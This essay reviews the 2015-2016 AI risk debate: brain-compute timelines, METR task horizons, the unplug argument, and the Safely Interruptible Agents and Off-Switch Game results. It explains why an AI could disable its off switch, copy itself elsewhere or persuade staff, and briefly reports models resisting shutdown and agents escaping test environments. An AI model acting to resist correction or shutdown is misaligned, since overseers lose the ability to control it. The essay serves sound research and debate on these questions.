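Krauss didn't explain how he got the figure of 10 terawatts, but the computing speed it implies can be estimated. Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was the world's fastest supercomputer in 2014, performed about 34 million billion arithmetic operations a second on about 18 megawatts, or roughly 2 billion operations per second for each watt. At that efficiency, 10 terawatts would support 2 × 10²² operations per second. This assumes that all the power goes to processing, although his figure also covered storage.

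Few estimates of the brain's computing power are anywhere near that high. The most thorough comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts. One of his methods is to count the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ below 10 percent. The figure implied by Krauss's power estimate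 is 20 million times 10¹⁵ and 20 times 10²¹.

Krauss's figure also seems hard to reconcile with the physical limit on erasing bits, which is about 3 × 10²¹ per second for a brain running on 10 watts. If each operation erases at least one bit, a brain doing 2 × 10²² operations per second would exceed that limit by a factor of about six. Carlsmith uses the same principle to set an upper bound, but he doesn't consider it conclusive, because a computer might need many operations to imitate one physical event in a neuron that uses little energy.

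That possibility is the best defense of Krauss's number. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain's electrical activity in fine detail would take about 10²² operations per second, which is very close to his figure. But a machine can do a brain's work without copying the brain in that much detail, as a calculator does when it adds.

The wait depends heavily on the starting figure. The table repeats Krauss's calculation with different estimates of the brain's speed, first at the efficiency of Tianhe-2 and then at that of the B200, an Nvidia AI chip that data centers began installing in large numbers in 2025. The B200 can perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on about 1,000 watts. The waits are based on a doubling every three years, the rate Krauss used.

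| Brain's operations per second | Power needed in 2014 | Doublings to reach 10 watts (years) | Power needed with B200 chips | Doublings still needed (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 5 kilowatts | 9.0 (27) | 4 watts | none |
| 10¹⁵ (probably enough) | 500 kilowatts | 15.6 (47) | 440 watts | 5.5 (16) |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of the range) | 50 megawatts | 22.3 (67) | 44 kilowatts | 12.1 (36) |
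| 10²¹ (probably more than enough) | 500 gigawatts | 35.5 (107) | 440 megawatts | 25.4 (76) |
| 2 × 10²² (implied by Krauss) | 10 terawatts | 39.9 (120) | 9 gigawatts | 29.7 (89) |

These figures somewhat overstate the chip's efficiency. They are based on its top speed, which real programs seldom reach, and leave out the power used for cooling and networking. If the true power were twice as high, each wait in the last column would be three years longer.

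The B200 is about 1,100 times as efficient as Tianhe-2, a gain of ten doublings in little more than ten years. Krauss's rate would have given three or four. But his rate was almost exactly right for the kind of computing he had in mind. The top machine on the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by efficiency, performed about 5.3 billion operations per second per watt in November 2014 and about 73 billion in 2025, which is one doubling every three years. Those machines calculate with 64-bit numbers, precise to about 16 digits. Neural networks don't need such precision, so chipmakers designed circuits that multiply large blocks of 16-bit numbers in parallel, and most of the extra gain came from those circuits.

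Krauss was therefore right that computers would have to change how they compute. Wilczek saw the same change under way in 2015, when he wrote that engineers were building the brain's parallel design into silicon. But the change was smaller than Krauss expected. He had predicted an architecture with little resemblance to the computers of his day, and today's AI chips are still digital and made of silicon.

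### Why the wattage matters less

Even with a perfect estimate of the brain's speed, the calculation would give only the date at which a computer could do a brain's work on a brain's power. A machine can be useful or dangerous long before that. Bach made a similar point about speed when he wrote that the fastest birds had not set a limit for airplanes. Airplanes are also useful even though they burn far more energy than birds.

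A better test is whether somebody can afford the electricity. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power for one brain's worth of computing would have cost $50 an hour with 2014 hardware, about what an American company paid for a skilled employee. With B200 chips it costs less than 5 cents an hour. The chips cost far more than the power, but no company would wait for power use to fall to 10 watts before using the machine.

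Tianhe-2 could already perform 34 times as many operations per second as Carlsmith thought would probably be enough, but nobody had the software to make it think. Carlsmith notes that his estimates cover only the computing power needed to run a finished system, which also needs enough memory and fast access to it, and that training the system takes far more computing than running it. A doubter in 2015 could have made a stronger case by citing the lack of software than Krauss did by citing the electrical power required.

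Computing power turned out to matter a great deal for the software, as some contributors had suspected. Seth Lloyd, who works on quantum computing at MIT, recalled in MIRI's selection that neural-network researchers in the 1980s had asked for much larger computers and millions of examples, and that their methods worked once they had them. Wilczek, in *Ecology of Intelligence*, a later talk, called the success of Moore's law "absolutely central" to progress in AI. Mather (2016), in *Bayesian Program Learning*, was less sure of this route. He thought AI had "jumped a bit closer" because a new program could learn from very few examples, and contrasted it with the "serious brute force" behind earlier successes. The language models of the 2020s used brute force on a scale few people had imagined in 2016.

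### What machines could do by late 2026

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in just under two years. Gershenfeld's warning about limits applies to this extrapolation too, but eleven years after he gave it, the doublings have not slowed.

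Models do less well when success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error if a computer can check its answers, but this is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

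Mathematics is the clearest example of a subject whose answers can be checked. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, specifies where a certain function equals zero, and these points determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average spacing. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

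The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Volunteers had confirmed it by the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Alpöge said that versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). He had guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI published in October each came from a single prompt to its models.

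In 2015 Krauss wrote that machines helped people do most of their science "by calculating for us," citing Mathematica, a program that does algebra for physics students. He wondered what machines would do once they could choose the questions as well as the answers. People chose the Riemann hypothesis, and METR's results on test design suggest that AI is still weak at choosing good questions. AI is better at finding answers. Human mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years.

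Krauss could fairly reply that he was writing about machines "competitive with consciousness," and that neither a time horizon nor a proof shows that a machine is conscious. Dyson could have said the same about the word "think." But those who warned about machines feared what they would be able to do, and on that subject "far off" has proved a poor forecast. Mather's "fairly soon" was better. Machines have reached expert level in some fields about a century before Krauss's date, running on chips that each use many times as much power as a brain.

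### Whether a long wait would have been a reason not to prepare

If Krauss had been right, though, and thinking machines were due in 2135, there would have been a respectable case for waiting. Someone trying in 1895 to make the computers of 2015 safe would have had almost nothing to work on, because nobody had yet built an electronic computer. Later researchers would also know more and probably have more money.

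That case requires near certainty about the date, which Krauss's calculation could not provide. Changing an assumption about the brain, well within what experts considered plausible, cuts his 120 years to 27. In his own answer for Edge, Bostrom thought there was so little information about the date of superintelligence that people should spread their bets over a wide range. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", used to say that human-level AI would arrive in five to five hundred years. The computer scientist David McAllester recalled this in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, and concluded that with so much uncertainty it was prudent to think about making AI friendly.

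Uncertainty about when such a machine will arrive favors starting safety research early. If making the machine safe takes 20 years of research, someone who is sure it will arrive in 2135 can begin in 2115. Someone who thinks 2135 is only the most likely date, and in 2015 sees even a 10 percent chance of arrival by 2035, has to begin at once or accept a 10 percent chance of finishing too late. Dyson's joke fails for the same reason, since a man who says he is often wrong should want some protection in case he is wrong again.

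Tegmark's comparison with fire is less helpful to his side. He wrote that people developed fire extinguishers and safety codes after learning to make fire, but they could do so because they survived the early fires and learned from them. His better argument was that the research problems are hard and involve several fields, so solving them will take a long time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose essay Häggström quotes, considered the idea that planning is prudent whether the machines are ten, a hundred or a thousand years away. He rejected it because he thought the alarm distracted from a more pressing problem, an objection about priorities that does not depend on when the machines arrive.

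Krauss wanted some preparation. He thought people should be particularly careful about letting machines command nuclear weapons, and he trusted well-designed systems with "numerous redundancies and safeguards," which somebody would have to design in advance. He was relaxed about other risks partly because he thought people could always end their partnership with a machine that did more harm than good, which, if true, means it hardly matters when the machines arrive.

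## 2015 and 2016: could people simply unplug the machine?

Krauss's assurance that people could always end the partnership is a version of the off-switch argument, the claim that a dangerous machine is no threat because people can cut its power. The idea is nearly as old as the computer. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments." He found little comfort in this, and said that even then people should, as a species, feel greatly humbled. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a mathematical study of whether a machine would disable its own off switch, quotes the talk at the start. In 2015 and 2016 the argument's best-known defender was Nye, who was much more optimistic about it than Turing.

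### Shoveling the coal

Nye made his case on the radio six weeks before the Musk episode, in a *Cosmic Queries* show about rocket accidents that StarTalk announced for February 8, 2015. A listener asked whether quantum computers might lead to a robot uprising. Nye said he was all for an uprising, provided there was "an infinite supply of electricity," because at present someone has to shovel the coal that keeps the robots running.

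Tyson said the machines would control the power grid and would not wait for anybody to plug them in. When Nye asked who would shovel the coal, Tyson replied "They will!", according to Raw Story. He added that it was not odd for robots to need a source of energy, since people have to eat at least three times a day. But he agreed with Nye that none of this sounded imminent.

They returned to the subject on March 22, after playing Musk's warning. The show's transcript does not name the speakers, but Motherboard identifies the two main ones. Nye said that people take computers for granted because they are so reliable, and forget that somebody is "literally or in a sense shoveling the coal." He asked what would happen if you unplugged the machine. Tyson answered, as people who share Musk's worry do, that Nye was assuming the machine "would let you unplug it." Nye asked how the machine would have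 created whatever stopped him, and said, "It seems like a solvable problem."

Shortly afterwards one of the others, apparently Tyson, told Nye that he kind of agreed: "At some point, you just unplug the dude." (Tyson changed his mind some years later.) Nye then brought up *Colossus*, a novel and film in which two superpowers connect the computers that control their nuclear weapons. People cannot unplug those computers because they have their own reactors. Nye did not think the reactors would be enough, because a nuclear plant also needs workers, for instance to move material in the waste ponds. He also doubted that a computer with no arms or legs could harm anyone. Somebody at the table replied that it would get other machines to do its bidding.

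The joke about coal has a serious argument behind it. A computer depends on power stations, cooling systems, spare parts and chip factories, and all of these depend on human labor. Until robots can do all of that work, a machine that killed everyone would soon break down, so one with long-term plans has a reason to keep people alive. Nye was right that no robots could do it in 2015.

But this only delays the danger. The machine would need people's labor, but it could get that without their approval. Power station workers do not usually ask what the electricity is for, and a machine with access to money could pay them. As Tyson's remark about food suggests, people are vulnerable too. Those in cities need electricity for their water, refrigerators and hospitals, so they could not leave the grid off for long.

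### Four things that have to be true

Nye's plug can protect people only if four claims hold:

1. People will notice the danger in time.
2. They can reach the switch.
3. They will be willing to use it.
4. The machine will not prevent them.

The switch works only if all four conditions hold on the same occasion. If each is 90 percent likely and independent of the others, it works about two times in three.

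An accident with ordinary software, which had no goals and was not hiding anything, has already tested the claim about noticing. On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital began using new trading software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. That server sent out millions of unwanted orders. Before the market opened, the company's system had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, employees could see that something was badly wrong but not what to turn off. They made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes.

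It might be harder to tell that a capable machine is dangerous. Bostrom had pointed out in *Superintelligence* that a machine whose goals conflict with people's has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because people would shut it down if it misbehaved. Good behavior at that stage is therefore poor evidence that a machine is safe, since safe and unsafe machines would act alike.

Kaku's shut-off chip would avoid the delay by switching the machine off when it detected murderous thoughts, without waiting for a person to decide. He told Big Think that Isaac Asimov had advocated something similar with his Three Laws, which are supposed to stop the robots in his stories from harming people. An automatic switch is a good idea in principle, and factories have used them for decades in machines that stop when someone opens the guard.

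But a murderous thought is much harder to detect than an open guard, because somebody would have to know what such a thought looks like among billions of changing numbers. If a machine had a million thoughts a day and the chip misjudged only one harmless thought in 100,000, the chip would still shut the machine off ten times a day, and the owner would soon ask for a less sensitive one. The chip might also be looking for the wrong thing, since the machine in Musk's example kills unhappy people to raise average happiness and has no hatred to detect.

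### Where the switch is

Nye seems to have pictured one computer with one plug, although Musk had just described a superintelligence improving itself "on millions of computers." Motherboard's report on the show took up this point with the example of Stuxnet, a computer virus that many people believe the US National Security Agency wrote to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plants. Stuxnet later spread across the internet and infected Russian nuclear facilities. Motherboard said it was easy to imagine a superintelligence spreading the same way.

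The comparison with Stuxnet is weaker than it looks, because a large AI model of the 2020s could not hide on people's laptops. Stuxnet took up about half a megabyte and ran on ordinary office computers. A large model can take up a million times as much space, and it needs a server full of specialized chips to run at a useful speed. But it could be copied to a data center in another country, where somebody else controls the power. Copying a terabyte over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes.

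Bitcoin, the digital currency, illustrates how hard it can be to stop a program that runs on many people's machines. In 2021 China, which then had roughly half of the computing power behind the currency, banned the business of running it. About half of the network's power disappeared within weeks, but the rest kept running, and by the end of the year machine owners in other countries had made up the loss. Bitcoin has no goal of surviving, but it survived because thousands of people made money by keeping it on.

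Most commercial AI is different. Companies run their best models in a fairly small number of data centers and can stop all the copies there from one control room, which is close to what Nye had in mind. His argument fails for models that a company has published for anyone to download, because the company cannot recall them.

### Who would want to press it

Krauss wrote that when a partnership does more harm than good, "we sever it," whether the partner is a human or a machine. But people often stay in harmful partnerships for years, because leaving is expensive or because they cannot agree that the harm outweighs the good. It also matters who "we" are, because the company that earns money from a machine may not be the one that suffers if it goes wrong.

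In August 2016, Nye made a video for Big Think, which IEET's *Worrying about the Robo-pocalypse Is a First-World Problem* (2016) presented as making fun of people who worry that AI might run amok. Nye argued that if people can build a computer smart enough to work out that it needs to kill them, "we can unplug it," as Fortune later quoted him. This does not follow, because a computer that smart could presumably also work out that people can unplug it.

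He then described the software that already runs airport trains and sewer valves. If people unplug these, he said, "the thing will stop. We still control electricity." That is true, but the trains and the sewage would stop moving too. After the StarTalk episode, Motherboard wrote that the only answer might be to pull the plug on computers that people need.

Engineers also work hard to keep such systems running. Nye had worked on three-channel autopilots at Boeing, and on StarTalk he said you can count on an autopilot when it is triple redundant. Redundancy, which Krauss also trusted, means that when one part stops, another takes over. This protects against breakdowns but makes a system harder to stop on purpose, unless the designers also add a way to stop all the parts at once.

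Deciding to shut down a system is easy when the danger is obvious and the outage costs little. But suppose the shutdown would cost $1 billion and the warning has a 1 percent chance of being right. By a simple expected-cost calculation, people should shut the system down only if the harm would exceed $100 billion. They may well have no idea whether it would, and whoever decides will get the blame for the outage if the warning was false.

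The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of this. In October 2018 one of these airliners crashed off Indonesia after flight-control software, acting on a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed its nose down. Regulators let the others keep flying, and grounded the model worldwide only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The Ethiopian crew used a switch to cut power to the motor that the software was driving, but by then the plane was going too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They seem to have restored the power to use the motor themselves, and the software pushed the nose down again.

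Regulators did eventually ground the Boeing 737 MAX, a valuable product, which supports Krauss's view. They acted only after a second plane had crashed, but the deaths caused by that delay were limited to the people on board. With an AI that could copy itself or do irreversible harm, there might not be time to learn from a first accident.

### Why a machine might resist

Nye reasonably asked how the machine would stop people and, implicitly, why it would try. The usual explanation for why, as in Bostrom's book, is that staying switched on is an *instrumental goal*, something a system pursues because it helps with its main goal. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for fetching a cup of coffee, with a 20 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 8. If it disables the switch, it loses 1 point for the delay but is certain to get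 the coffee, so its expected score is 9. A robot that always chooses the plan with the higher expected score will disable the switch.

A robot doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation would be a subgoal for most objectives. Russell's version, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat, is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

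In this example, the argument would fail if the robot lost 3 points by disabling the switch, because it would then do better to leave the switch alone. A lock on the switch may therefore be enough for a weak machine. The argument also requires a system that can represent the switch and plan around it. A chess program will sacrifice pieces to avoid checkmate, but it will not try to stop someone from closing its window, because it calculates only what happens on the board. Nearly all the machines that Nye and Krauss knew in 2015 had the same limitation.

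Later systems have more ways to act on such a goal because they can write software, send messages and reason about their own situation. They might not need to build anything, since they could copy themselves, hide a mistake or persuade an employee that shutting them down was unwise. In 2025 and 2026, some AI models resisted shutdown in tests, and some AI agents got out of their developers' test environments. People can therefore no longer assume that a machine will leave its off switch alone, although these incidents do not show that any of the systems could have held out against a determined operator.

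A designer might try to fix the coffee robot by also giving it points for shutting down. But if shutdown earns too few points, the robot still disables the switch, and if it earns too many, the robot switches itself off instead of fetching coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an earlier attempt at this kind of fix could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

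Nye had called the problem solvable, and by the time of his August 2016 video a few researchers were trying to solve it. This seems at odds with his conclusion that there was little to worry about, since even a solvable problem needs people to work on it, preferably before the solution is needed.

### The big red button

In June 2016 MIRI announced *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher with ties to Oxford and MIRI. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Orseau and Armstrong wanted an operator to be able to press a "big red button" without teaching the system to avoid the button.

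One of their examples is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside, which matters more, for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it earns nothing. Its average reward for trying to carry boxes is therefore at most 0.5, and it learns to stay inside and sort. The owner didn't want this, but the robot learned it because it treated the interruptions as part of the job.

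Orseau and Armstrong proposed making the robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that one common method, Q-learning, already does this under certain conditions. A Q-learning system rates an action by the best move it could make next, even if a person then forces it to make a different one. Another method, Sarsa, rates an action by the move that actually follows, so interruptions affect what it learns, but a simple change corrects this. For the proof to hold, the button must also work only some of the time at first, so that the system can explore, and its chance of working must then rise towards certainty.

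They presented a further result as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The result concerns an idealized learner that no real computer could run, and it shows that resistance is not inevitable. But they assumed that the designers had already given the system the right rewards, whereas people who worry about superintelligence mostly expect the rewards to be wrong. A robot that ignores interruptions also has no reason to protect the button, so if the quickest route through the warehouse ran over it, the robot would gain nothing by going around.

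### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, all at Berkeley, wanted to design a machine with a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their machine tries to do what is best for a human but is not sure what that is. When it has thought of an action, it can carry it out without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the switch.

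Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine does best by leaving the switch in working order, because the human knows whether the action is good and the machine can learn that it is bad from the human pressing the switch.

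Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, which adds 6(1 − *e*), and a bad one goes ahead with probability *e*, which subtracts 4*e*, so deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*. With an error rate of 10 percent, deferring is worth 5, far more than the 2 from acting at once. At 40 percent the two options are equal, and above that the machine serves the human better by ignoring her.

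This threshold depends on how sure the machine is. If it gives the action a probability *p* of being good, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring is better only when *e* is below 1 − *p*, meaning the human is less likely to be wrong than the machine.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring beats acting if the human errs |
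|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | less than 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | less than 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | less than 1% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never |

In the last row, a perfect human would only confirm what the machine already believes, so deferring and acting are equally good. If there is even the smallest chance that the human will make a mistake, bypassing the switch becomes the better choice for the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a machine that is certain what the human wants has a reason to disable its switch unless she is perfectly rational. This is true even if the machine's certainty is unjustified.

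Their own model of human error is a little more realistic. They suppose that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so that the chance of letting an action worth *U* go ahead is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, she wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 12 percent of the time and an action worth 1 about 45 percent of the time. When the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve, its gain from deferring, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

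Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

μ is the average value the machine expects from the action, and σ² is the variance of its beliefs, a measure of its uncertainty. E[π′] is how strongly, on average, the human's willingness to let the action go ahead rises with its value. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what her judgment adds, and the second is what people would lose if the switch went off at random. The machine should defer when Δ is positive, which requires that the machine be uncertain enough and that the human respond to how good the action is.

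*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve for the machine's beliefs and the formula for human mistakes, since neither is typically realistic. It gives the machine's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that this choice depends on only five statistics.

A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's objective is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. This is reasonable but uncomfortable, because the theory would also have a machine ignore adults if it rated their judgment as poorly as a toddler's.

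An overconfident machine is hard to correct, but designers cannot solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want cannot pick out a useful action to propose. In the paper's simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more deferential than that reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

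The game also assumes that the machine can learn what the human wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine has other sources of information, it may have a reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. As it learns more, it becomes less uncertain about what she wants and has less reason to defer to her.

In the original game, the human knows what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that she can see everything the machine can, and then even perfect rationality on her part is not always enough to make the machine defer to her. Suppose she knows only that actions of a certain kind do harm 60 percent of the time, while the machine has checked this one and found it to be worth +10. She would sensibly press the switch, and the result would be 0. A machine acting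 in her interest would therefore go ahead without asking. A machine that had made a mistake in its checking would do the same, and she would have no way to tell the two apart.

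## 2015: science fiction, malice and what machines would want

Whether a machine resists its off switch depends on what it is trying to achieve. In 2015 the two sides also argued about where a machine's aims would come from, and they often mentioned films when they did.

### Arguing with films

Tegmark put together the 2014 article and recruited its co-authors, according to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*. Hawking and the others asked readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction, but then used *Transcendence* to explain the idea, and wrote that an explosive change "might play out differently from in the movie." James Barrat, author of the AI risk book *Our Final Invention*, admitted in HuffPost that the warnings sounded like "a tired sci-fi trope." Later in the article, he asked when HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space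 Odyssey*, would learn to program himself.

Doubters used films to suggest that the fear of intelligent machines came from fiction. When Nye described *Colossus* on StarTalk, somebody said it was *War Games* all over again. The suggestion that a computer could get other machines to follow its orders led to a joke about *The Terminator* and a thermostat. Pinker wanted to put aside "the sci-fi disaster plots." Brockman asked his contributors to do the same, naming *Blade Runner*, *Her* and *The Matrix*, among others. Boing Boing's *Very big thinkers ponder* (2015) reprinted his request, and a reader commented below it that the next topic should be unicorns.

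Writers choose gripping plots, and they would have made films about rebellious machines whether or not such machines were possible, so the films are not evidence either way. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, three decades before anybody built one, but he also wrote about a time machine and an invisible man. Pinker listed confident predictions that failed, such as nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives examples of the opposite mistake, including the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Both lists are accurate, but neither helps anyone decide whether AI is more like underwater cities or nuclear energy.

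If someone fears AI only because of *The Terminator*, pointing this out takes away their reason, but it doesn't rebut arguments that don't depend on the film.

Pinker's better complaint was that disaster scenarios "are cheap to play out in the imagination." His example was an evil genius who releases an army of robots. The genius would need technical brilliance, a taste for pointless murder, loyal and competent helpers, perfect secrecy and a lot of luck, and multiplying the probabilities of all these gives a very small number. That is a sound way to judge a single scenario, but the total risk comes from all scenarios together, including those nobody has thought of. If there were 100 unrelated ways for things to go wrong, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10 percent. People who warn about AI can't reach that figure just by inventing 100 scenarios,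 though, because many would rest on the same assumption and would fail together if it were false.

### What films get wrong

Films distort the subject by usually giving the dangerous machine a human body. Tyson pointed out that real robots seldom have one when the Associated Press interviewed him in May 2017 for a story about *Alien: Covenant*, carried by iNFOnews. He said the robots that weld cars look like machines rather than mechanics, since the human form "is not very good at anything." He said of rogue androids, "I can shoot the robot," and described himself as "completely fearless of AI."

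The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organization, agrees with Tyson about bodies but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that a superintelligence would need only an internet connection, because it could make money and pay people to do physical work for it. Tyson's gun would not stop a program running in a data center.

Films also often show machines suddenly becoming conscious. In *Terminator 2*, the military network Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29, 1997, and soon starts a nuclear war. Tyson doubted that anyone could program self-awareness into a machine when scientists do not understand their own consciousness. He may be right, but the Future of Life Institute considers consciousness irrelevant to the risk, since a driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same harm whether or not it is conscious.

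These films are probably most misleading when they show machines that hate people, because this suggests that a machine has to turn against people before it can harm them. The doubters' main argument was about this idea.

### Where a wish to dominate would come from

Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and wrote that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself." He argued that some people want to rule others because natural selection shaped certain testosterone-sensitive circuits in the primate brain, and that computers have no such history. He accused the pessimists of projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines, and found it telling that so few of them imagined AI developing "along female lines," able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

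Good evidence supports Pinker's distinction between intelligence and the desire for dominance. Hens fight over rank without being clever, and a program that beats the world chess champion isn't built to seek rank. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, took up Pinker's argument in February 2017. In a passage reproduced by Edge, he wrote that doomsday scenarios often depend on a "false analogy" between natural and artificial intelligence.

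Bostrom had started from the same premise as Pinker, that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. Pinker concluded that a brilliant machine need not want power, while Bostrom concluded that its goals need not be good. Both conclusions follow, because we can predict very little about what a machine will do if we know only that it is intelligent.

Tyson made a similar point about emotions in the spring of 2015. In *Should we fear AI?*, a post about a HuffPost collection of quotations, the blogger SelfAwarePatterns praised his advice not to "program emotions into robots." The blogger argued that emotions are instincts that animals evolved, and that a machine without them would have no motive to take over the world. A reader replied that engineers would be more likely to evolve or teach a complex AI than to program it.

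The reader was right. The developers of today's language models choose the training examples and how to score the model, and a computer then adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well. No line of code sets the model's motives, so developers can't make the model safe by leaving that line out.

### Krauss on machine conscience

Krauss, by contrast, was reassured by the prospect that machines would turn out rather like people. Big Think summarized his view as a belief that thinking robots would develop consciences, though he didn't use the word "conscience". He said that people always present computers as if they could not have empathy or emotion, but that an intelligent machine would learn from experience as a conscious animal does. He therefore found it hard to believe that such a machine could not have many human characteristics.

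A machine capable of empathy would not necessarily develop it. Psychopaths also learn from experience, and many can state moral rules accurately without caring about them. Ambition and spite are human characteristics too, so machines that became like people by learning could acquire the drive that Pinker expected them to lack. Tyson's advice is also hard to reconcile with Krauss's argument, because keeping emotions out of machines would keep out the empathy that Krauss was counting on. Another SelfAwarePatterns reader thought that giving machines "pro-social emotions" might be the best protection, but added that nobody had ever done this with a system smarter than people.

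Krauss was more convincing about the present. He said the dangers of AI came mostly from people who overestimate their devices and assume they need no further monitoring. This warning about human overconfidence holds whatever goals machines turn out to have.

### The ants and the dam

Hawking answered the argument about motives in October 2015, in replies to questions from Reddit users. Tegmark (2015) reprinted the exchanges about AI in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. An AI teacher told Hawking that he had "The Terminator Conversation" with every class. He told his students that the real danger was complicated software behaving unpredictably, and that such software had no motives and no "evil morality." He asked whether his view could be reconciled with Hawking's.

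"The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking told a teacher. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, he wrote, and people would be in trouble if those goals did not match theirs. He asked the teacher to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric project that would flood an anthill. The teacher presumably doesn't hate ants, but the ants would drown anyway. Tegmark told the same story that month in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, so the two men had probably discussed it.

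A biologist then put an objection to Hawking that was almost identical to Pinker's. Species compete, he wrote, because billions of years of selection have shaped them to reproduce, and there was no reason to think an AI would be interested in that. Hawking agreed that people should not assume machines will have the goals of evolved creatures, but he argued that an AI could still seek survival and resources because they are useful for almost any goal.

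The dam example shows why harm doesn't require hatred. Suppose the best site for a dam would produce 100 megawatts and flood an anthill, while the second best would produce 99 megawatts and flood nothing of interest. If the engineer's instructions mention only electricity, the engineer will flood the anthill to gain about 1 percent more power. An ant-hater would give the ants' survival a negative value and might sacrifice some electricity to drown them. But the ants also drown if the engineer gives their survival no value, or values it at less than one megawatt.

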